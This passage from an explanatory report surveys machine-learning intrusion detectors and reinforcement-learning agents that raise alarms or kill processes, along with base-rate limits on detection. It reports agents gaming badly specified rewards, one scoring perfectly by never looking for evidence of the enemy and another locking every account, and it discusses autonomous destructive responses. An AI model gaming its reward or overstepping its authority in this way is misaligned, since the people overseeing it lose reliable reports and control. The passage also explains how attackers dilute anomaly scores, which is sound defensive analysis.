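The process then produces twelve more events, each with a probability of 0.5. They add 8.32 to the sum, and the score falls to 16.65 / 16, or about 1.04, which is below the threshold. The improbable event is still in the trace, but the later events have lowered the average. This can happen without any effort by the attacker if the attack is a small part of a long trace, but an attacker can also insert harmless events deliberately.

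Designers use an average because a plain sum makes longer sequences look more unusual. In an example from Fournier and colleagues, two equally normal web requests consist of calls that each have a probability of 95%. The request with 16 calls has a joint probability of 44%, and the one with 24 calls has a joint probability of 29%. The team therefore used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of S and gives both requests the same value, 1.05. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the network just as uncertain. In the worked example it falls from about 8 to about 2.8, so it is diluted in the same way.

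One alternative is to average over short windows and keep the highest result. Another is to keep only the most surprising single event.

| Rule | Score after 4 events | Score after 16 events |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole trace | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| Highest average in any window of 4 events | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Most surprising single event | 6.21 | 6.21 |

Both alternatives retain the effect of the improbable event, but they also give harmless processes more chances to trigger an alarm. If one harmless window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold and the windows are independent, a harmless process with 1,000 windows has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, neighbouring windows are similar, so false alarms tend to cluster, but long-running processes still get more of them.

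The single-event rule is even more sensitive. If the network's probabilities are accurate, an event with a probability of 0.002 occurs in about one in 500 such situations during normal use, so a busy server will soon produce one. The designer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss attacks whose individual events are less surprising. A whole-trace average is better at catching a process that behaves slightly oddly from start to finish. The best rule depends on how the attack's unusual behavior is spread across the trace, which the defender does not know in advance.

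### The 2016 system-call language model

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method*, a paper from Seoul National University, treats system calls as words and traces as sentences. Its network converts each call into an embedding, passes it through an LSTM and predicts the next call. The researchers trained it on 833 normal traces from the Australian ADFA-LD dataset, then used it to score 4,372 other normal traces and 746 attack traces by average negative log probability.

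The team trained three versions: one with a single layer of 200 units, one with a single layer of 400, and one with two layers of 400. To combine them, they took each version's score for a trace and subtracted that version's median score on the normal training data. They multiplied any negative result by 0.001 and averaged the three results. A very low score from one version therefore cannot cancel out a high score from another. The combination reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.928, compared with 0.890 for a plain average and 0.859 for a vote. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack trace scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

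At a threshold that caught 90% of the attack traces, the detector flagged 16% of the normal ones, or roughly 670 attacks caught, 75 missed and 700 false alarms. Attacks are much rarer on a real machine. If 20 of 10,020 processes were malicious, the same rates would give 18 correct alarms and 1,600 false ones. At the same detection rate, two earlier methods that also used only the raw calls had false positive rates of 23% and 42%. Another that relied on hand-crafted features had a rate of 13%, slightly better than the LSTM.

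The detector did much better on older data. On the 1998 DARPA records it caught all 41 attack sessions while flagging 2.3% of the normal ones. The researchers then applied the same network, without retraining, to traces of a printing program from the University of New Mexico. It caught 99.8% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 5.5%, about as good as a network trained on that program. This suggests that a detector trained on one machine can work on a similar one. But all 2,002 attack traces in the printing data were of one type, and the researchers did not test whether a detector could transfer between these old systems and the newer Linux machine.

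The team did not test attacks made to resemble normal activity, leaving that for future work. The study also used complete recorded traces, so it doesn't show how early in an attack the score would cross the threshold, or how accurate the detector would remain as the software on the machine changed.

### Naming programs from call counts

Dymshits and colleagues at PayPal trained an LSTM without attack labels by having it identify the program that produced a sequence of per-second call counts. They proposed raising an alert when the network cannot identify a process with confidence, when it identifies a process as a known malicious program, or when a process behaves like a different program from the one its name indicates. The third kind of alert is attractive because each process's name serves as its label.

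The team first tried this on a small mail system. For a week they recorded programs that fetched, scanned, stored and delivered email, then trained the network on 80% of the data from the 28 most common processes. On the remaining 20%, its average precision and recall were both about 92%, compared with 86% and 84% for the best simpler method. More elaborate versions, including one that also read each sequence backwards, did hardly any better. The test on PayPal's production servers was harder in one respect, because the network had not been trained on data from those servers. The team summarises its results as 90 to 93% accuracy at identifying processes.

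Neither test included any of the three alerts. A recall of 92% means that the network misidentifies about eight in every 100 ten-second sequences. On a machine with 100 busy processes, that could make eight of them look like impostors every ten seconds. A strict confidence requirement would remove many of these, but the team does not report how many would remain. The test also does not show what happens when an intruder takes over a genuine mail server and leaves most of its usual work running, in which case the counts might still fit the server's name.

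### The cloud study

The highest figures come from Kimmell, McDole and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Based Online Behavioural Malware Detection Techniques for Cloud Infrastructure*. They ran a web service on virtual machines like those cloud providers rent out, with simulated customers and a live internet connection, and infected it with 113 Linux malware programs, one per run. Each run lasted an hour, and the malware started at a random moment between minutes 30 and 40. A script recorded the processor, memory and disk use of every process every ten seconds, which gave 360 snapshots per run and 40,680 in all.

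The team trained LSTM classifiers on 67 runs, tuned them on 23 and tested them on the remaining 23, so the malware in the test was new to them. Accuracy, precision and recall all exceeded 99%. A bidirectional version, which also reads its input backwards, was no more accurate and generally took longer to train.

Separating the runs in this way was better than mixing snapshots of the same malware between training and test. But the number of samples overstates the study's size, because snapshots taken ten seconds apart on the same machine are nearly identical. The test measured how the detector handled 23 malware programs in one web service. The study also had no full hour without malware for comparison. Clean snapshots always came from the earlier part of a run, so if any recorded measurement grew with running time, the network could have used it to tell clean snapshots from infected ones.

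Each input was a single snapshot, so the network did not follow a process through time. The "sequence" it read was the list of up to 120 processes in that snapshot, and shuffling the list changed the results by only one or two percentage points. The network classified the whole machine, so an analyst would still have to find the malicious process. Kimmell and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test several infections at once or malware that spreads between machines. They also averaged the measurements of processes with the same name and command, which could hide a malicious process in a group of harmless ones.

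### What has joined or replaced recurrent networks

Transformers, the networks behind modern chatbots, have become prominent in host-based detection, according to *LIGHT-HIDS* (2025). A transformer computes a weight for every earlier event and combines the events according to those weights, rather than carrying a hidden state from step to step. It can therefore use an event 2,000 calls back as directly as the last one. However, the number of pairs of events it must compare grows with the square of the trace's length. A trace of 1,000 events has about 500,000 pairs, and one of 10,000 events has about 50 million.

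Fournier and colleagues compared the two designs on over two million web requests, which averaged about 1,100 calls each under normal conditions. They trained both on normal operation and tested them on six unusual conditions. Most were misconfigurations, but two could be an intruder's work: a heavy processor load, as from secret cryptocurrency mining, and disabled encryption. The LSTM had the higher F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on the processor load, at 94% against 85%, while the transformer had the higher score on disabled encryption, at 98% against 85%. The LSTM matched or beat the transformers on three of the six conditions, apparently because most of the useful clues were close together.

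These scores overstate the performance of both designs, because the team set the threshold separately for each condition using examples of it, and unusual requests made up between 36% and 50% of each test. Larger transformers predicted the next call better but were worse at detecting the unusual conditions. They had become good enough at prediction to give high probabilities to everything, including the behaviour they were meant to flag.

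LSTMs also remain in use. In *WADE*, Campestrini, Zanero and Kirda (2026) trained one for each of 67 WebAssembly applications, which are programs that run inside a web browser. The network predicts the next function the program will call. The detector combines four sets of thresholds by a weighted vote and can raise an alarm at any step. It missed no attacks and had a false alarm rate of 0.42%. The team preferred an LSTM because it processes events as they arrive. A transformer restricted to past events can do that too, but it needs more computation for each successive event. Monitoring a single application is a narrower task than monitoring a whole computer, and the team excluded attacks that corrupt data without changing the order of function calls.

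Graph neural networks address a different weakness, which is that unrelated events get mixed together. They update the numbers for each process or file using those of its neighbours in a graph, so two related actions can be close together in the graph even if thousands of other events separate them in time. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, regroup system calls by the file, connection or other resource they act on, then use a graph network to relate the processes involved. The regrouping alone raised the F-score of one simple classifier from 29% to 77%, although others gained much less. The full system missed 0.8% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless samples. It needed labelled attacks for training. The test used the team's own collection of 1,309 harmless and 329 malicious samples, so the system's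 performance on another organisation's computers is unknown.

Large language models contain knowledge of attacks that a small network trained on one machine lacks, but some researchers still use them to predict the next event. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes LogGPT, which flags a log entry if it is not among the model's most likely predictions. Checking each entry separately prevents a long average from hiding an unusual one, but the flagged entry may still be rare and harmless.

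Others use general-purpose models to read the logs directly. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on records from the DARPA exercises and another dataset. On one group of machines, average precision was 84% for the 2018 exercise but 24% for the noisier one in 2019. The researchers also made the task easier by cutting each window of logs around a known attack, which a defender cannot do. They concluded that the models were better suited to sorting and investigating alerts than to primary detection. The strongest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, have since had several successors, which may well do better.

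Language-model agents already do this kind of investigation in research systems. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph network to raise alerts and a team of agents to investigate them. One agent compares suspicious items with examples of normal behaviour, another looks for related events, and a third proposes missing steps in the attack. In five attacks from the 2018 exercise, the initial alerts contained 14 of the 49 pieces of evidence in the official account. The agents increased this to 33 or 40, depending on the language model. However, they miss any attack that triggers no alerts, because they start from those alerts. Without the examples of normal behaviour, the agents kept confirming harmless oddities as attacks until they ran out of computing resources.

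The newer designs therefore fix only some weaknesses of recurrent networks. Transformers and graphs can connect events to earlier ones that an LSTM would not have retained, and agents can check whether a surprising event has an innocent explanation. But averaging a transformer's probabilities dilutes an attack just as averaging an LSTM's does, and a graph network still depends on what its designers recorded as normal or malicious. All of these designs also depend on the sensor. Heinzl and Nissl found that 28 of 38 recent papers on graph-based detectors either assume the recorded evidence is trustworthy or leave tampering out of scope.

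## How reinforcement-learning agents decide to raise an alarm or kill a process

After a recurrent network scores a process, someone still has to choose a threshold and decide whether crossing it should alert an analyst or stop the process at once. A reinforcement-learning agent learns to make this choice by trial and error, using numerical rewards and penalties that its designers assign to each outcome. Reinforcement learning suits intrusion detection in some ways, but simpler methods did as well or better in the two experiments on processes described below.

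### The decision problem

The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state is what the agent knows at a given moment, such as how much a process has written to disk. The actions here are to wait, raise an alarm or kill the process. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

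r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

In an invented example, an agent can kill a process, raise an alarm or wait one second. It gains 10 points for killing a malicious process and loses 30 for killing a harmless one. It gains only 5 for raising an alarm if the process is malicious, because an analyst takes time to respond, and loses 1 if the process is harmless. If the agent waits, a malicious process does 5 points of damage, but its behaviour then reveals that it is malicious and the agent kills it for 10 points. Waiting is therefore worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4 points if the process is malicious and 0 if it is harmless.

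| Chance that the process is malicious | Wait | Alarm | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −22 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 3.2 | −2 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 4.7 | 8 |

With these numbers, the agent should wait when the chance is below 50%, raise an alarm between 50% and about 85%, and kill the process above that.

A real agent does not know these chances. Q-learning avoids the need for them by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards what happened:

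Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, "max" picks the best action available there, and α is a small learning rate. Suppose the estimate for waiting is 2 and α is 0.1. The estimate rises to 2 + 0.1 × (−5 + 9 − 2) = 2.2 if the process turns out to be malicious, and falls to 1.8 if it turns out to be harmless. Over many similar processes, the estimate settles near the true average.

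The original form of Q-learning stores a table with one estimated value for every pair of state and action, which is impossible when the state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a value for each action. During training the agent sometimes acts at random, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries. Killing makes this learning especially difficult, because an agent that always kills a certain kind of process early in training never finds out what that process would have done next.

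The theory also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Security tasks often break this assumption, according to *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers. An attacker may hold a stolen password or a hidden foothold that no sensor has recorded, so two situations that look the same to the agent can develop very differently. To compensate, designers can include recent events in the state or give the agent a recurrent network as a memory. The review found that 40 of the 66 papers had not fully dealt with the problem.

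### Attacks with no clear start

The best argument for reinforcement learning in this field is an old one, that an agent can learn to detect attacks without being told when they began. Draelos and colleagues at Sandia noted that ordinary training, such as teaching a network to read handwritten letters, compares the network's output with the right answer at every step. With an intrusion, nobody may know at which step normal activity became an attack. A reinforcement-learning agent instead receives a reward at the end of a session if it raised an alarm at any time during an attack, and a penalty if it missed the attack or raised a false alarm. The learning algorithm then has to determine which of the agent's choices led to the reward or penalty.

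However, it is difficult for an agent to learn which earlier choices led to a late penalty. Sandia's agent used a discount factor of 0.9 and took one step for each audit record, so a penalty at the end of a session counts for about 0.5% of its value 50 records earlier and almost nothing 100 records earlier. Many sessions in the public data of the time had thousands of records. A discount factor closer to 1 carries the penalty further back, but the agent then has to consider many more choices that might have caused it.

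A recurrent classifier that gives its score after the last event can also learn from a single label for the whole trace, without delayed reward. Reinforcement learning adds a way to learn when to act, which matters if waiting brings more evidence but allows more damage.

Designers who know the label of every training example can often do without reinforcement learning. In the invented example above, a classifier that accurately estimates the chance of malice can match the ideal agent's choices with only two thresholds, 50% and 85%, which the designer can calculate from the penalties. McFadden and colleagues warn against treating unrelated samples as a sequence, since an agent may then learn connections between them that do not exist. For such tasks they recommend contextual bandits, which learn from rewards but treat each decision separately.

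Draelos and colleagues also hoped that the agent would keep learning after deployment, with a system administrator supplying the rewards. An administrator who investigates an alarm can say whether it was false. But the agent receives no penalty for missing an attack that nobody discovers, so it would learn that not raising an alarm was correct. Over time, it could become worse at detecting the stealthiest attacks.

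### The Sandia experiments

The team recorded its data on a Sun workstation running Solaris 2.5. In most of the attacks, an ordinary user tried to gain full control of the machine, and the recording stopped once the attempt succeeded or failed. The researchers turned each audit record into 35 numbers, including the type of event, the user's identity and a short code for the file name. A statistical method then compressed these to 17 while keeping 99% of the variation. Their partner at the University of Missouri-Rolla used a different encoding with 711 numbers.

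They first tried an Elman network, which is essentially a simple recurrent network without gates. They trained it to output 0 for normal activity and 1 for an attack, with the target rising gradually at the start of each attack because one or two records are seldom enough to recognise an attack. The output sometimes jumped for a single record during normal activity, so they replaced each output with the median of five neighbouring outputs before applying a threshold of 0.5. The trained network separated attacks from normal activity, including one stretch of each that was not in its training data. A later version with two small hidden layers separated seven attacks from clean data. However, its test recording contained the same seven attacks as its training data, in a slightly different order, so the result is little evidence that it can detect new ones.

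The reinforcement-learning system, called an adaptive critic design, had two main parts. An action network read the audit data and decided whether to raise an alarm. A critic network estimated J, the total discounted penalty still to come. If U(t) is the penalty at step t, training moved the critic's estimate J(t) towards

U(t) + γJ(t + 1)

This resembles the Q-learning update, except that the system minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. The action network then adjusted its weights in the direction that the critic predicted would lower the cost. The penalty was −1 (a reward) for an alarm during an attack, 1 for a missed attack or a false alarm, and 0 for raising no alarm when there was no attack.

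The first version mostly failed. The researchers trained it on eight sessions with attacks and eight without, and repeated the experiment several times. In most runs the critic gave the same output for every input, so the action network had no information about which action would be better and learned nothing. It usually ended up reporting an intrusion every time, though in some runs it never reported one.

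The team then rebuilt the system, giving each network its own recurrent layers and training the networks alternately, with one held fixed while the other learned. A small hard-coded component calculated the penalty from the agent's output and a label that indicated an intrusion. This seems to have lost much of the benefit of delayed reward, because the label marked when an attack was under way.

The new version learned to separate three attacks from clean data. It also responded differently to two attacks that were not in its training data, one that floods another machine with garbage and one that exploits a disk-formatting utility. Its outputs were often far from their targets. Their range also shifted during training, so a threshold that worked after ten rounds might have failed after twenty. The report gives plots but no detection or false positive rates, so the result is hard to compare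 with later work.

A harder test used a recording called Variant. The team ran three successful attacks and, between them, harmless programs with the same nonsense file names and some of the same typed arguments, so a detector could not succeed by memorising a name. The adaptive critic had difficulty even learning this recording, and most of its errors were in the normal stretches, where they would have been false alarms. The Elman network also trained on it. Draelos and colleagues concluded that, overall, the Elman network's results were comparable to the adaptive critic's, if not better. They expected the adaptive critic to do better on more difficult problems, but no experiment of theirs showed this.

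### What a false alarm is worth

The simple penalties in these experiments treated all attacks alike. Draelos and colleagues had proposed a more detailed scheme but did not use it in the runs they reported. It set a penalty of 100 for a false alarm and zero for correctly staying silent. The other penalties depended on how serious the attack was, with negative values serving as rewards.

| Outcome | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
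|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attack | −10 | −1,000 | −10,000 |
| Detected attempt that failed | −10 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Missed attack | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

These numbers determine how sure an agent should be before it raises an alarm. Detecting a successful high-impact attack instead of missing it improves the score by 11,000, which is 110 times the penalty for a false alarm. An alarm is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above about 0.9%. The threshold is about 8% for a medium-impact attack and 91% for a low-impact one. Under the simple penalties, it is 33% for every attack.

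A site could reasonably choose such a policy, but false alarms take up its analysts' time. If they can investigate only 50 alarms a day, the hundredth false alarm does more harm than the first, because it delays work on a real attack. A fixed penalty of 100 per false alarm doesn't reflect this. The table also gives a failed medium- or high-impact attempt only a tenth of the value of a successful one, although the same report calls detecting failed attempts just as important.

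The team considered using the adaptive critic only to adjust the settings of an existing detector as conditions changed, for example by lowering the threshold when an attack seemed likely. They tried this idea on eXpert-BSM, a rule-based detector, and found that changing its settings by hand changed its results. But they dropped the idea because eXpert-BSM could not take new settings while running, and building the controller looked like at least as much work as building a new detector.

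### When to stop emulating a file

Antivirus software often runs an unknown file in an emulator or sandbox before allowing it on the real machine. This inspection stops after a fixed time or a period of inactivity, and malware can exploit this by doing nothing harmful until it is over. In 2019, Wang, Stokes and Marinescu proposed using a reinforcement-learning agent to decide when to end the inspection.

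The agent can either continue observing the file or stop and classify it. Suppose it loses 50 points for a wrong verdict and 1 point for each further 1,000 system calls it observes. If another 1,000 calls would reduce the chance of error from 10% to 6%, the expected loss from errors would fall by 2 points, more than the 1-point penalty for delay, so the agent should continue. If they would reduce it only from 6% to 5%, the expected loss would fall by just half a point, so the agent should stop. The agent can give more time to a file that has been quiet but looks unfinished than to one that is plainly harmless.

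This problem suits reinforcement learning better than most others in the field because the agent's choices determine what evidence it gets, and its mistakes during training harm nobody. The designers can also run each training file to the end and work out what would have happened if the agent had stopped at any given point.

No stopping rule helps with malware that recognises an emulator and does nothing malicious while it runs there. Rhode, Burnap and Wedgbury (2021), in *Real-Time Malware Process Detection and Automated Process Killing*, therefore argue for monitoring programs as they run on the real machine as well. They also argue that the software has to kill malicious processes without waiting for a human, because some malware does its damage in seconds.

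### Killing processes at Cardiff and Airbus

Rhode and colleagues, who worked at Cardiff University and Airbus, collected 3,604 harmless and 2,792 malicious programs. They ran these on a virtual Windows 7 machine, with up to 35 harmless applications open alongside each malicious one. At most, 95 processes ran at once, excluding the operating system's own. For each process they repeatedly recorded 26 measurements, including processor and memory use, disk reads and writes, network packets and the number of child processes. Some of their models also used measurements of the whole machine, bringing the total to 37.

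The test malware came from a more recent collection than the training malware, and many of its families were new. This made the test much more realistic than a random split. The F-score of a recurrent network with gated units fell from 97.4% on validation data from the older collection to 74.9% on the newer malware.

Killing processes made the errors worse. A classifier that judges a process every second can correct a mistake a second later, but not if it has already killed the process, so each further measurement is another chance to kill a harmless process. In the test on the newer malware, the recurrent network killed 92% of the malicious processes and 40% of the harmless ones.

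The team tried three remedies. One was to require more than one alert before killing. Another was a deep Q-network, which received a reward for each right decision and an equal penalty for each wrong one, multiplied by the number of processes affected. The last used the fact that the researchers already knew every label. Instead of letting an agent discover the value of killing a process by trial and error, they calculated it:

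value = (2y − 1)(1 + N)(1 + y e⁻ᵗ)

Here y is 1 for a malicious process and 0 for a harmless one, N is the number of its child processes, and t is the time in seconds. Killing a malicious process with two children has a value of 6 at the start and about 3 after five seconds, while killing a harmless one with two children has a value of −3. Ordinary regression models were trained to predict this value, and a process was killed if the prediction was positive.

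The table shows some of the results on the newer malware. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, and boosting builds a model in stages, with each stage concentrating on the errors of earlier ones.

| Method | Malicious processes killed | Harmless processes killed |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, one alert | 91.8% | 40.4% |
| Random forest, one alert | 92.5% | 32.8% |
| Random forest, two alerts | 88.0% | 18.5% |
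| Random forest, four alerts | 75.0% | 14.6% |
| Boosted trees predicting value, four alerts | 56.0% | 5.0% |
| AdaBoost predicting value | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| Deep Q-network | 26.9% | 44.5% |

The Q-network did worse than chance. A program that killed 44.5% of all processes at random would have caught 44.5% of the malicious ones, but the Q-network caught 27%. Most other versions of it killed everything or nothing. McFadden and colleagues recommend comparing every trained agent with one that acts at random, which would reveal failures like the Q-network's.

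Rhode and colleagues suggest that the agent killed processes too early to learn how harmless ones normally continue. The reward may also have been poor, since it depended on whether a program was labelled malware and not on the damage it did. The team describes the state as measurements from a single moment. Waiting is less useful to an agent that cannot remember what it saw before, although some of the measurements, such as the time since the process began, carry a little history. A different reinforcement-learning method might have done better. Some of the regression models, which all used a similar measure of value, rarely killed harmless processes, so the trial-and-error training was probably a large part of the problem.

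Requiring a second alert before killing a process was the most useful change and by far the simplest. It cut the share of harmless processes that the random forest killed from 33% to 18%, and allowed only 4.5% more of the malicious ones to survive. However, the two alerts can occur at any time in a process's life, so long-running programs on real machines could still collect two false ones. Averaging the last two predictions avoids this and did almost as well, killing 89% of malicious processes and 21% of harmless ones.

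The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of 14%, but the detailed results and the discussion give 18% for the same model, so 18% is the better figure to quote. The test also used an unusually favourable mix of processes, since the published scores are consistent with one another only if about 40% of the processes were malicious. With 20 malicious processes among 10,020, a system with the same rates would kill about 18 malicious processes and 1,850 harmless ones. Rhode and colleagues say the system is not ready for use.

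### How much damage the killing prevented

The researchers also tested whether the detector acted in time, which a detection rate does not measure. They chose 22 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. All of them worked without an internet connection and began encrypting within seconds. The researchers ran each sample for 30 seconds, with and without a model that kills processes, and counted the damaged files.

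| Model | Files damaged | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,997 | – |
| Decision tree, average of two predictions | 3 | 99.98% |
| Random forest, two alerts | 1,464 | 92.7% |
| Boosted trees predicting value, four alerts | 15,432 | 22.8% |
| AdaBoost predicting value | 20,578 | none |

The random forest detected all 22 ransomware samples, but each sample still damaged about 67 files because the model needed a second alert and had to collect more measurements. The single decision tree was faster and saved almost all the files, but it also killed 34% of the harmless processes in the main test, which would make a computer nearly unusable. The ransomware damaged more files with the AdaBoost model running than with no detector because its speed varied from run to run.

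This is good evidence that automatic killing can stop fast ransomware, since an average sample damaged about 900 files before a person could have responded. The evidence does not apply to an intruder who copies a few documents over several months. That kind of theft causes no burst of disk activity to detect, and killing the process a few minutes later would make little difference.

In live tests, the models killed the program that the researchers were using to control the virtual machine, so the team had to write an exception for it. Military computers run many security and networking tools, which often behave somewhat like malware. Some malware used so much memory that the detector collected no data for tens of seconds. Under normal conditions the detector was fast enough, taking under 0.3 seconds on average to collect the data, classify 65 processes and kill those it flagged. Rhode and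 colleagues note that an attacker might inject code into a legitimate process to make the detector kill that process.

### A West Point detector for unknown attacks

*DQN-IDS* (Tiwari, Bastian and Kul, 2026) describes a recent Q-learning detector for types of attack absent from its training data. The US Military Academy at West Point, where Bastian works, partly funded the research. The detector reads summaries of network connections, called flows, rather than the behaviour of processes, and the team tested it on public civilian datasets.

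A convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns in its input, first assigns each flow to one of ten known classes (nine kinds of attack and one of harmless traffic). A deep Q-network then labels the flow "known" or "unknown" using only three measures of the first network's confidence: the highest class probability, the gap between the two highest, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. The idea is that the first network will usually be less confident about traffic unlike anything in its training data.

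On the main dataset, the system correctly labelled 1,384 of 1,602 unknown flows, or 86%. The paper's headline F-score of 97.8% is higher because it measures success at recognising the known flows, which were six times as common. The system did worst on harmless traffic, labelling only 77.5% of it correctly, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to a tendency to call it unknown. On a busy network, that many errors would overwhelm analysts. When they trained and tested the system on a second dataset, it caught 89% of unknown flows but mislabelled 28% of the known ones.

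Reinforcement learning probably contributed little. Labelling one flow does not affect which flow arrives next, and McFadden and colleagues advise against treating such tasks as sequences. With a discount factor of 0.95, most of each estimated value came from later, unrelated flows. If flows arrive independently, those later flows add the same amount on average to the value of both actions, so they make training noisier without changing which action is better.

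Tiwari and colleagues kept one typical point for confident predictions and one for unconfident predictions, and rewarded the agent for choosing whichever was closer to the current flow. A program could make that comparison directly. The team reports that its agent scored better than fixed thresholds and an earlier system, but does not report a comparison with this direct rule. The improvement could therefore come from the choice of the three numbers and the two typical points. McFadden and colleagues found similar uncertainty about the source of the gains in half of the papers they reviewed.

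Half of the 1,250 flows used to set up the second stage were unknown traffic, although the paper says the method needs no labelled examples of unknown attacks. A defender who collected 1,250 flows from an ordinary network would probably capture few or no new attacks, and the least confident predictions would then mostly be for odd but harmless traffic.

### Agents that respond

A responding agent changes the machine it is defending, while a detector only reports what is happening. The agent's errors can therefore do damage themselves, and its actions alter what it observes next. This makes response a sequential problem, which suits reinforcement learning better than detection does.

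The most detailed military design keeps the two jobs apart. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, describe software that a NATO research group proposed for vehicles, ships and drones. The group assumed that enemy malware would get into such platforms, and that jamming or radio silence would often cut them off from human experts. The agent would therefore have to act alone. The design gives it five main functions:

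| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sensing and world state identification | Collects data and works out what is happening |
| Planning and action selection | Proposes responses and chooses among them |
| Action execution | Carries out the response, monitors its effects and adjusts it |
| Collaboration and negotiation | Coordinates with other agents when communication is possible |
| Learning | Uses experience to improve the other functions |

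A learned detector like those discussed so far would be part of the first function. Separating the functions lets engineers replace the detector without retraining the part that acts, and lets commanders restrict the actions without making the detector less sensitive. An error in the first function still affects the rest. For example, a good plan for removing malware is harmful if there is no malware.

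Kott and colleagues give an example in which an infected maintenance computer passes malware to a parked vehicle. One agent detects the vehicle's management system scanning the network and warns the others. Another detects a change to a configuration file outside scheduled maintenance and requests diagnostics. The agent in the radio system then rejects further configuration changes. The agents isolate their systems and begin recovery only after that. Most of these steps are reversible, whereas killing a process can destroy unsaved work or interrupt a control program at a bad moment.

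The design permits destructive actions, such as deleting software, but only within rules of engagement and on the agent's own computer. Kott and colleagues accept that an action may break a friendly computer or corrupt important data, but argue that commanders have to weigh this against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. The argument is reasonable in combat but much weaker for an office network in peacetime, where a person can usually be reached.

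Q-learning is one of several ways such an agent might learn. It is attractive because it needs no complete model of how a computer responds to each action, which Kott and colleagues consider almost impossible to build. They caution that it may train poorly when plans have many steps with complicated timing. In the most cautious of their options, the agent does not learn at all during a mission. In another, it learns only to report what it has found, and in the boldest it changes its behaviour during the mission. Even learning before a mission raises the same accreditation problem as retraining a detector.

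The reward is harder to define for a responder than for a detector. In a deliberately simplified illustration, Kott and colleagues suggest that experts could give each observation a negative score, which is lower the more strongly the observation indicates enemy activity. In one example, the agent deletes a suspicious file, then observes enemy traffic, and the outcome scores −0.09. In another, it plants a fake password file and receives an alert from another machine, and the outcome scores −0.57. The second response may well have been more useful, since the trap revealed where the intruder was. An agent trained on these scores would learn to avoid finding evidence of the enemy, and could get a perfect score by not looking for any. McFadden and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a network defender with a badly chosen reward locks every account.

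Experiments on a simulated network of 13 machines show how narrow a trained responder can be. A defender tries to keep an attacker away from a critical server, and the best possible score is zero. One type of attacker goes straight for the server, and the other tries to take over the whole network on the way.

| Defender trained against | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the wandering attacker | Score against a mixture |
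|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Wandering attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

A defender trained against the direct attacker did more than five times as badly against the other one. Training against both reduced the worst failures, but against a mixture of attackers it was only slightly better than training against the direct attacker alone, a difference well within the margin of error. The simulation made the attacker and defender take turns, which real attackers do not do, and changing who moved first was almost as harmful as changing the attacker's strategy. When a defender had trained in a simulation where it always moved first, letting the attacker move first lowered its score from −17.2 to −72.7.

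Such weaknesses are easy to miss in published work. Of the 66 papers in the review, 44 did not adequately examine how much results varied between training runs, and 47 did not fully show that the agent had finished learning. More than half did not fully deal with changes in the environment over time, most often because they assumed an attacker who never changes strategy. A military responder would face opponents who deliberately change strategy, including some who study the defender to mislead it.

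## Statistical and logical limits on detection

Better training data or a better-chosen reward would prevent some of the errors described so far. Any detector, however good, would still make others, because attacks are rare and some leave the same records as ordinary work. It is also logically impossible for a program to decide correctly, for every other program, whether it is a virus, but the rarity of attacks causes far more trouble in practice.

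### Base rates

Suppose the computers on a network start a million processes a day and ten of them are malicious. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% catches 9.5 of the ten on average. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless processes, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If π is the base rate, the share of all processes that are malicious, then

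share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. An alarm from this detector is informative, since it makes a process about 95 times as likely to be malicious as before. But the chance before the alarm was one in 100,000, and 95 times that is still under 0.1%.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they interpret a positive result. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

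Axelsson then considers a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, whereas raising the false positive rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. The false positive rate therefore largely determines whether anyone can trust the alarms. Several detectors in the studies Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this site, although the best came close to the requirement.

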